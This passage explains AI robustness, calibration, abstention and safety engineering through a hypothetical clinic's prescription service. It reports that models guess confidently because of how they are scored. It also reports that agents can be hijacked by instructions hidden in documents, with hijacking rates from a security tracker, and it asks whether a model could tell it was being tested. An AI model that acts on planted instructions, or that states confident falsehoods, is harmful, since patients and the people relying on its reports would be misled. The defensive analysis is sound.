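A system that withstands one accidental change may not withstand another, so calling a product "robust" means little without naming the changes it can withstand. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5's score for extracting medical information fell by only 2% when the patient's account contained irrelevant detail, but by 39% when the language was emotional. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found a similar difference in small language models. Replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered their scores by 1.4 percentage points on average, while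 inserting false content lowered them by 7.2.

### Training on worst-case changes

Four methods dominate the technical work, and they offer different kinds of protection.

| Method | What it guarantees | Against which disturbance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing, though known attacks succeed less often | Changes like those in training | Slower training and often lower ordinary accuracy |
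| Worst-group training | Accuracy on any mix of the groups, if it holds within each one | A new mix of known groups | Lower average accuracy, and enough labelled cases for every group |
| Randomised smoothing | The same answer within a calculated distance, with a small chance of error | Any change smaller than that distance | Many runs per input and lower accuracy |
| Formal verification | A stated property for every input in a stated region | Whatever the region describes | Heavy computation, which limits the size of the network |

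Adversarial training exposes a system to attacks while it learns. Its goal is to choose the model's weights θ so as to achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training input, y is the right answer, and f is the model. L measures how wrong the model's output is, and δ is a change to the input no larger than ε. The inner part searches for the δ that makes L largest, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights to reduce that L. Each step of adversarial training is slower than a step of ordinary training because it includes the inner search.

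The search for harmful changes to an input usually finds one but can't establish that it is the worst. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful defence that lacks a proof of robustness. It adds that stronger attacks later broke many unproven defences, and cites evidence that networks trained to resist attacks tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. A clinic with no likely attackers would be giving up accuracy for protection it may not need.

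### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training protects against a change in the mix of patients. Instead of minimising the average error over all cases, it minimises the error in whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average error in g ]

In the template example, the template rule is 0% accurate in its worst group and the medical rule is 96% accurate in its worst group, so this method chooses the medical rule. That choice lowers average accuracy at the old clinic by two points but avoids the collapse in accuracy when the doctor retires.

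The guarantee holds because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the groups, so it can't be lower than the accuracy in the worst group. If the service is right at least 96% of the time in each of the four groups, it will be right at least 96% of the time in any mixture of them. Distributionally robust training extends this idea from a list of groups to a set of possible distributions, such as all those within a certain distance of the training data.

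But the arithmetic holds only if the accuracy within each group is known and stays the same. Only ten of the 1,000 requests came from frail patients on the ordinary template. Even if the system got all ten right, its true error rate in that group could be as high as 26%. And if the clinic takes on a nursing home whose residents resemble none of the four groups, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Developers can widen the set of distributions to allow for such surprises, but this usually lowers ordinary accuracy further.

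### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee for almost any classifier, however large. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so if nearly all of them gave the same answer before, most still will.

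Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far the input can move before the answer might change:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, σ is the amount of noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

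The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image, where each value runs from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 9 brightness levels out of 255 in any 1,000 values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by one level gives a distance of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, which is outside the radius. Nobody would notice this change and the classifier would probably handle it, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. A photograph taken in a darker room would be much further outside the radius.

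The method also requires a lot of computing. To certify one ImageNet photograph, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds. They could only estimate the probabilities from these samples, so they accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer 12% of the time.

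| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the image. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a system that mistakes a diseased retina for a healthy one can have a large certified radius for that wrong answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, along with several negative results about the method.

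### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a region, usually by calculating the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose the last step of a small network computes the score 2a − b, and a positive score means "refuse". If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3 across the region, the score is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. This proves that the network refuses every input in the region, without testing each one.

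In a real network the calculated ranges are often too wide, because they include combinations of a and b that no input produces. The lowest calculated score might then be negative even though no real input gives a negative score. To settle the question, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so proofs about large networks quickly become impractical to compute.

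In 2025 the National Academies concluded that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. They judged that existing methods could not feasibly be scaled up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

The latest international competition shows progress but doesn't overturn that conclusion. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 of them and found an input that violated the property in the other 1,182. Two researchers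 built the runner-up, which settled 3,108, in two months, with Anthropic's Claude models writing most of the code.

The 94% applies to problems that researchers designed for these tools. The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters (adjustable weights), but it is an old design, and only 18 of the problems involved it. Two of the networks were vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. They had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because the researchers who proposed them had shrunk them to make verification possible. Large language models have billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint on verifying GPT-type models.

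Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One benchmark used networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks in the benchmark, the winning tool could not reach a decision within 1,000 seconds on 5% of 60,000 images.

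The tools themselves can contain errors. The winner gave one incorrect or unsupported result, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Ladner and colleagues hope that future tools will have to produce proofs that other software can check.

A perfect tool for networks of any size would still need a description of the inputs to cover. The National Academies point out that a change in the weather often can't be expressed as a simple set of pixel changes. Writing a formula for all the ways a patient might describe chest pain would be even harder.

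Researchers are trying to get around this by training a second network to generate the variation. In one competition benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a car ahead. One number sets the distance to the car and four control the surroundings. The verifier then checks that another network estimates the distance correctly across a range of those numbers. The proof covers every image the generator can make within that range, but it doesn't cover conditions the generator never learned to produce, such as fog.

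Verification is more practical for small networks with a few numerical inputs. A long-standing benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions uses networks with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. If an insulin-dosing system used a network of that size, its developer might be able to prove that a higher blood-sugar reading never leads to a lower dose, other things being equal. No comparable proof is available for a large language model that reads a patient's free-text account.

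### What a clinic can do now

A clinic that buys a language-model service will therefore have to rely mainly on testing. It can run the system on its own recent records before any decision takes effect and have doctors check the results. If they find no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1%. But if only 15 of those cases came from nursing-home residents, the rate for residents could be as high as 18%. The clinic should include extra cases from small, high-risk groups, even though the sample will no longer match the clinic's usual mix of patients.

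The clinic can also test the service by removing information. If the clinic deletes the kidney test from a record where the result should determine the decision, the service should stop and ask for it. If the service renews the drug anyway, it probably wasn't relying on the test. The clinic can run this check without an attacker or access to the model's weights, and can repeat it after every update.

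Once the service is running, the clinic can monitor its inputs and decisions for shifts in patients' ages, record formats, the number of missing fields or the share of requests refused, for example. In the template example, the service would normally refuse about 40 of the 200 requests a day. After the doctor retired, it would refuse none, and a simple alarm would catch this on the first day. A shift that affected two patients a week would probably go unnoticed.

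Alur and colleagues point out that monitoring has a more basic limit, because the right answer is usually not available while the system is running. An alarm alerts the clinic that something has changed, and doctors then have to check a sample of cases to find out whether the decisions have become worse. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a new drug interaction could make old decisions dangerous without changing the inputs.

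Narrowing the operating conditions may protect the service more than testing or monitoring. The service could accept only record formats it has passed tests on, and send everything else to a doctor. It could take drug names and doses from a pharmacy database instead of from documents patients upload, which would give attackers fewer places to hide instructions. Limiting attempts also helps. The attacker who had a 95% chance of success with 300 phrasings would have only a 5% chance with five, provided they couldn't open new accounts.

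These restrictions reduce the number of patients the service can help, and some also remove useful information. A form with fixed answers protects the system from unusual wording, but a patient whose symptom isn't on the list can't report it. The clinic could add a free-text box and send any request that uses it to a doctor. The amount of work saved would depend on how many patients use the box.

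## How can an AI system know when it is likely to be wrong?

If a clinic sends every free-text request to a doctor, most of the requests the doctor reviews are ones the AI would have decided correctly. The doctor would have less to review if the system could pick out the requests it was likely to get wrong. A service that is wrong on 10% of requests could then handle the other 90% alone. If its errors were unpredictable, a doctor would have to review every decision that matters.

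### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two versions of the prescription service each decide 10,000 requests and get 9,000 right. Version A always reports 90% confidence. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue to which 1,000 decisions are wrong. Version B is just as accurate and just as well calibrated, but its confidence varies:

| Version B's confidence | Requests | Errors |
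|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 300 |
| 55% | 1,500 | 675 |

If a doctor took over the 3,000 requests in the bottom two rows, 975 of version B's 1,000 errors would be among them. With version A, the clinic could only pick 3,000 requests at random, which would include about 300 errors.

Version B has good discrimination, because its correct decisions usually have higher confidence than its wrong ones. It scores 0.91 on the scale in Princeton's *Methodology*. Version A has no discrimination and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

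Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. A system that reported 70% confidence whenever it was right and 60% whenever it was wrong would be badly calibrated. But a clinic that noticed the pattern could catch every error by sending all answers with confidence below 65% to a doctor.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident, but a small network of a 1990s design was not. They suggest that overconfidence arises because training can still improve a network's score by raising its confidence after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

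Their remedy, temperature scaling, adds a single number T to the network's last step, which turns a raw score z for each option into a probability:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. An ordinary network has T = 1. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of cases they kept out of training, and a T above 1 lowers the network's confidence. If the raw scores are 4 for "renew" and 0 for "refuse", the network gives renewal a probability of 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2, so the decision is still to renew.

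Guo and colleagues measured the effect by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced this gap from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers increased the gap to 25.49%, because it fitted chance patterns in the small set of held-out cases.

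Temperature scaling would not help version A. With only two options, it moves every confidence in the same direction and leaves the requests in the same order, so discrimination does not change. The correction also has to match the conditions in which the system is used. The National Academies note that a self-driving car can keep adjusting its calibration because its sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went. A clinic may not find out for months that a renewal was wrong.

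### Answering only some of the cases

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also the share of cases answered. With a threshold of 99.9%, version B would handle 50% of requests and get 0.1% of those wrong. With a threshold of 99%, it would handle 70% and get 0.36% of those wrong, and with a threshold of 80%, it would handle 85% and get 3.8% of those wrong.

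Even one error in 1,000 may be too many. The clinic could drop review at one serious error in 6,000, so if all of version B's errors on its easiest requests were serious, its error rate on them would still be six times too high. Good discrimination reduces the number of errors that take effect, but a clinic still needs a system that is very accurate on the cases it keeps.

The clinic also has to verify the error rate above the threshold, and a high threshold leaves few cases to check. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested a procedure that guarantees a minimum accuracy above the threshold, where the user chooses the probability that the guarantee is wrong. As they rejected more images, the guaranteed accuracy eventually fell, because too few images remained to support a strong guarantee. On images of tumour tissue,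 they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways to combine an AI model with physicians to find signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays.

| Who reads the X-ray | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% |
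| Physician first, AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% |
| AI alone | 84.7% |
| AI first, physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% |

In the best arrangement, the AI could decide up to 79% of cases without a physician. The uncertainty ranges in the last two rows overlap, so the true gain over the AI alone could be smaller than two points. The result is still encouraging because the physicians, though less accurate than the AI overall, seem to have improved on it in the cases where it was unsure.

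### Training a system to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the clinician would be. If an AI system is 80% likely to be right about a faint shadow and radiologists are right about such shadows 70% of the time, handing the case to a radiologist makes an error more likely. Researchers therefore train a separate model to choose between the AI's answer and the clinician's. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, training this model requires a set of images, each recorded with the AI's prediction, the clinician's diagnosis and the true answer.

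Google DeepMind (2023) described one such system, CoDoC, developed with Google Research. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. But the researchers calculated this from diagnoses that radiologists had made in their ordinary work. Radiologists who received only the cases that the AI referred to them might read those cases differently.

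Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases that need a doctor. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added such an estimate to a deferral method and tested it on X-rays showing fluid around the lungs. The new version deferred 36% of patients to a doctor, compared with 69% for the old one, at the same F1 score of 0.96.

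### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method. For example, if the prescription service can renew a prescription, refuse it or order a test, the clinic might want the list to include the right decision at least 99% of the time.

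1. The clinic collects 999 past requests that the system did not see in training, and doctors establish the right decision for each.
2. For each request, the clinic takes the probability that the system gave to the right decision and subtracts it from 1. The resulting score is 0.02 if the system gave the right decision 98%, and 0.95 if it gave it only 5%.
3. The clinic sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.93.
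4. For each new request, the system lists every decision with a score of 0.93 or less, which means every decision to which it gives a probability of at least 7%.

If the system gives 95% to renewing, 4% to refusing and 1% to ordering a test, the list contains only renewal. If it gives 60% to renewing, 35% to a test and 5% to refusing, the list contains renewal and a test, and the clinic could send the request to a doctor.

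The guarantee holds because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the right decision is on the list. This works even if the system's probabilities are poor, but the lists are then too long to be useful.

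The 99% is an average over requests and over the sets of 999 cases that the clinic might have collected. About one clinic in 20 would, by chance, get a threshold that leaves out the right decision at least 1.6% of the time. The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular patient or group. Mehrtens and colleagues give an invented example in which a 90% guarantee holds overall, but the list includes the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients. In their own test on skin photographs, the lists included the right answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

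A clinic can set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough cases from each. With a 1% target, the formula gives no usable threshold for a group with fewer than 99 cases, and a clinic may struggle to find that many for a rare disease.

Mehrtens and colleagues warn against letting the AI act whenever the list has only one entry, because the guarantee covers all lists together. Take a test with two possible results and a 90% guarantee. The system could list both results for 90% of patients and a single wrong result for the other 10%. The guarantee would hold, but every decision the AI made alone would be wrong. A real system would rarely be this bad, but a clinic that wants to control errors among the cases the AI decides should use selective prediction.

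### Guarantees after a change of patients

The argument about ranks fails if new patients differ from those in the calibration set. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee failed on tissue images from other hospitals, and on images from the same hospitals when only the share with tumours changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much larger drop in a stress test. Five models learned to detect chronic kidney disease from records at a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients had it. Their lists were meant to include the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 80 to 98% of the Indian test patients but for only 21 to 25% of 97 patients in Boston, 23 of whom had the disease. The test was deliberately extreme,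 because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data.

The models' outputs showed little sign of trouble. One model gave only one answer for each Boston patient and was right about 23 of the 97, the same score it would have got by diagnosing everyone with the disease. A clinic that relied on long lists of answers to alert a doctor would have received no alerts from that model.

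Detecting a change in the data doesn't show how much the change has harmed a system's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each case, the models gave a list of possible answers. The share of lists that contained the right answer fell by less than one percentage point on some tasks and by more than 70 on others. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop. On the worst-affected tasks, the models became more confident while making more errors.

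### Why language models guess

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but no pattern reveals the birthday of a person whose obituary appeared once. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

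Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% likely to be right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores therefore select for guessing. If a wrong answer cost L points, a model with a chance p of being right would gain from answering only if

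p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

The final version of the argument appeared in *Nature*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

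| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy alone makes o4-mini look better, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The researchers propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

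Scoring is probably only part of the explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences also rewards making things up. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted by Axios, blames the many goals other than truth that companies optimise for, such as speed and user satisfaction. If these explanations are right, better tests would remove only some of the pressure to guess.

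Other researchers doubt that anyone can eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be correct on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. This seems sound for a narrow service, because the proof does not rule out a system that declines most inputs, but the system still has to abstain on the inputs it would otherwise get wrong.

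### Do models abstain when errors are costly?

Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much an abstention was worth. All four abstained more often as the stakes rose. But when the penalty for an error was the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

An increase in abstentions may also have little to do with the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, instructing them to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. Adding an instruction to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

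The models barely used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. These models are far smaller than the best commercial ones, which did respond to the stakes in OpenAI's test. Still, if a clinic told a system to "refuse unless you are 99% sure" and saw many refusals, the clinic could not conclude that the system was following the rule.

The clinic could instead apply the threshold in ordinary software outside the model. Moon did this by asking each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, taking the probability it gave to "yes", and recalibrating that probability on questions with known answers. Raising the threshold then never increased the number of answers. But the calibration did not carry over well. When the required probability was 75%, thresholds calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than letting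 the models answer "I abstain".

### Several answers instead of one

A clinic could also run the system twice, or run several systems, and act only when the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tried the simplest version, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers conflicted. Judging by their scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This is a good trade wherever errors do serious harm. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, because it had made the same mistake twice.

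Voting helps less when the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems are each wrong once in 100 requests. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong about once in 3,400 requests. If they always fail on the same requests, the vote will be wrong once in 100, and the clinic will have paid for three systems to get the accuracy of one. Even if only a tenth of each system's errors came from requests that all three get wrong, the vote would be wrong at least once in 1,000.

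In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, far more than independent errors would have produced. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

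AI models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse than the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it counted weak models equally with the best one.

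More accurate models may be less useful as checks on each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong option out of nine. A few of those questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make the models' errors look more similar than they are.

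Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to send a request to a doctor, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Checking the answer against different information, such as the pharmacy's record of what the patient last collected, is less likely to repeat the model's mistake. The clinic's random audits should also include decisions on which the models were confident and unanimous, because a confidence threshold or a vote would not flag errors in those decisions.

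## How can the harm from an AI failure be limited?

Some wrong decisions will take effect no matter how well a system estimates its confidence. Safety engineers therefore work out how much harm each kind of failure could do, set stricter limits for the worse ones, and design the rest of the service so that one mistake does as little damage as possible.

### Targets that depend on severity

Aviation has some of the clearest targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of an airliner's systems by their effects and sets a limit for each class.

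| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

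The FAA normally sets no limit on the probability of a fault in the passenger entertainment system, because such a fault doesn't affect safety. But it requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also regards a calculated probability as insufficient evidence by itself, since the calculation is uncertain. Because nobody can test a complex system in every possible state, the FAA recommends checking how the developers wrote and verified the requirements, with more rigorous checks where a failure would do more harm.

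Industrial plants use a more general standard, IEC 61508, whose first part is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard covers electronic systems that perform a safety function, such as shutting down an overheating reactor. Each function gets one of four integrity levels, each allowing a tenth as many failures as the level below. For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 means fewer than one in 100 million hours, according to a chart by the manufacturer PR electronics. For a function that rarely has to act, the limits are one failure in 10 occasions at level 1 and one in 10,000 at level 4.

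IEC also bars developers from setting a failure target below a billionth per hour, or one in 100,000 occasions, for a single system. In 2010 it considered these limits the best that relatively complex systems could achieve.

### Why the targets don't fit a general-purpose model

Engineers can list what an airliner's systems do and ask what would happen if each function failed. A general-purpose model might be used to write a birthday poem or to advise on a drug dose. How serious a mistake is depends on the use, and the developer can't list all the uses.

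Relays wear out at random, so engineers can estimate how often they fail. Most of an AI model's errors are more like design errors, which cause a failure whenever the conditions for them occur. The IEC accepts that nobody can generally calculate the probability of such failures, so developers may claim to have met the target if they follow all the required methods. No one has a list of methods that would justify the same claim for a large language model.

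For the hypothetical prescription service, a limit on dangerous errors per request makes more sense than a limit per hour. The service handles 200 requests in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour. To stay within the hourly limit for level 1 in continuous operation, it could make only one dangerous error in 2.5 million requests. That is about 400 times stricter than the one in 6,000 at which a doctor's review stopped paying for itself. A clinic ten times as busy would need an error rate ten times lower to meet the same hourly limit, even though handling more requests would not in itself increase the risk to each patient.

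IEC 61508 does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series of standards, so the clinic could not look up the level it needs. It can still use the same approach by setting limits for the service's particular functions, but to do that it has to know how the service could hurt someone.

### A hazard analysis of the prescription service

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The clinic begins by listing the losses it wants to prevent:

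- a drug injures a patient;
- a patient comes to harm by going without a drug;
- somebody sees a medical record they have no right to see.

It then looks for hazards, which are states of the service that could lead to a loss if circumstances are unfavourable. One hazard is that a patient holds a valid prescription for a drug that has become dangerous for them. Another is that a patient runs out of an essential drug while nobody is dealing with the request. The clinic should define hazards as things it can control. For example, it can stop an old prescription from staying valid when a patient's kidneys get worse, even though it can't prevent the decline itself.

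The next step is to ask how each action the service can perform could create a hazard. STPA uses four standard questions, applied here to issuing a renewal.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Constraint on the service |
|---|---|---|
| The service acts when it shouldn't | It renews a blood-pressure drug for a pregnant patient | Never renew this drug unless the patient has recently confirmed that she is not pregnant |
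| It fails to act when it should | It refuses an epilepsy drug and tells no one | Pass every refusal of an essential drug to a doctor the same day |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It renews before the kidney test comes back | Issue the renewal only after reading the result |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | It renews for 90 days when the next blood test is due in 30 | Never renew beyond the date of the next required test |

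The analysts then work out how the service could break each constraint. The pregnancy constraint might fail because a hospital recorded the pregnancy in a system the clinic can't read, or because the patient doesn't yet know she is pregnant. Asking the patient would help in the first case, but only a test would help in the second.

STPA also covers the people around the software. A clinic manager who accepts a new model version without repeating the tests is taking an unsafe action, and the analysis should include a constraint against this.

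This analysis starts from the injured patient, so it would probably have revealed that the service's written rules overlooked pregnancy. But it still depends on what the participants know. If none of them knows that grapefruit juice strengthens some cholesterol drugs, the table will omit that interaction.

### The safety case and its critics

The clinic could now assemble a safety case. Its main claim might be that, for adults at this clinic and 40 listed drugs, renewing a prescription without a doctor's approval causes no more serious harm than renewing it with approval. Several smaller claims would have to support the main one.

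| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a critic would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has found the important hazards | The STPA tables | Did a pharmacist or any patients take part? |
| The service obeys the constraints | Tests of the software that enforces them | How often is the pregnancy field blank or out of date? |
| Serious errors are rare enough | 30,000 reviewed requests without a catch | Has the supplier changed the model since? |
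| Staff can detect and undo a failure | Results of a practice drill | Would it work on a Sunday, with half the staff away? |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | A comparison of test records with live records | Could the model tell that it was in a test? |

The claim about rare errors is probably the weakest, because the reviewing doctors may have seen only what the AI had collected, as in Utah's pilot. A critic could ask the clinic to contact a few hundred patients and compare their accounts with the service's records.

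Safety cases also tend to be biased towards approval, because the people who write them usually want the system to go ahead. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, so they treated the analysis as a formality. People could easily make the same assumption about an AI service that has run for a year without complaints. One remedy is to pay somebody outside the project to argue that the service is dangerous.

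### Limiting what the system is able to do

The surest way to enforce a constraint is to take the decision away from the model. If the clinic's instructions tell the model to renew only 40 drugs, it could still misread them and renew a drug that isn't on the list, but it can't cause that error if the pharmacy's software rejects every other drug.

The principle of least privilege extends this to everything the agent can access. Casper and Mindermann describe it in their companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus. An agent should have only the permissions its current task needs, and should lose them when the task ends. While handling one patient's request, the prescription agent could read that patient's record but no other patient's.

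These limits hold even if an attacker takes control of the agent. For example, someone who hijacks a prescription agent that can issue only 40 low-risk drugs still can't use it to get opioids. Hijacking is a real possibility. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, tested how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could hijack an agent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the most resistant model was hijacked within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and the least resistant 94.3%.

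A simple check outside the model can reduce the remaining errors. Suppose one request in 1,000 would be dangerous to grant, and the AI wrongly grants one in 50 of those. One request in 50,000 then leads to a dangerous renewal. If a separate software rule misses one dangerous request in 100, independently of the AI, the rate falls to one in 5 million. As with models that vote, the gain is much smaller if the AI and the rule tend to miss the same requests, for instance because both read a record that lacks a crucial fact.

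### Undoing, falling back and stopping

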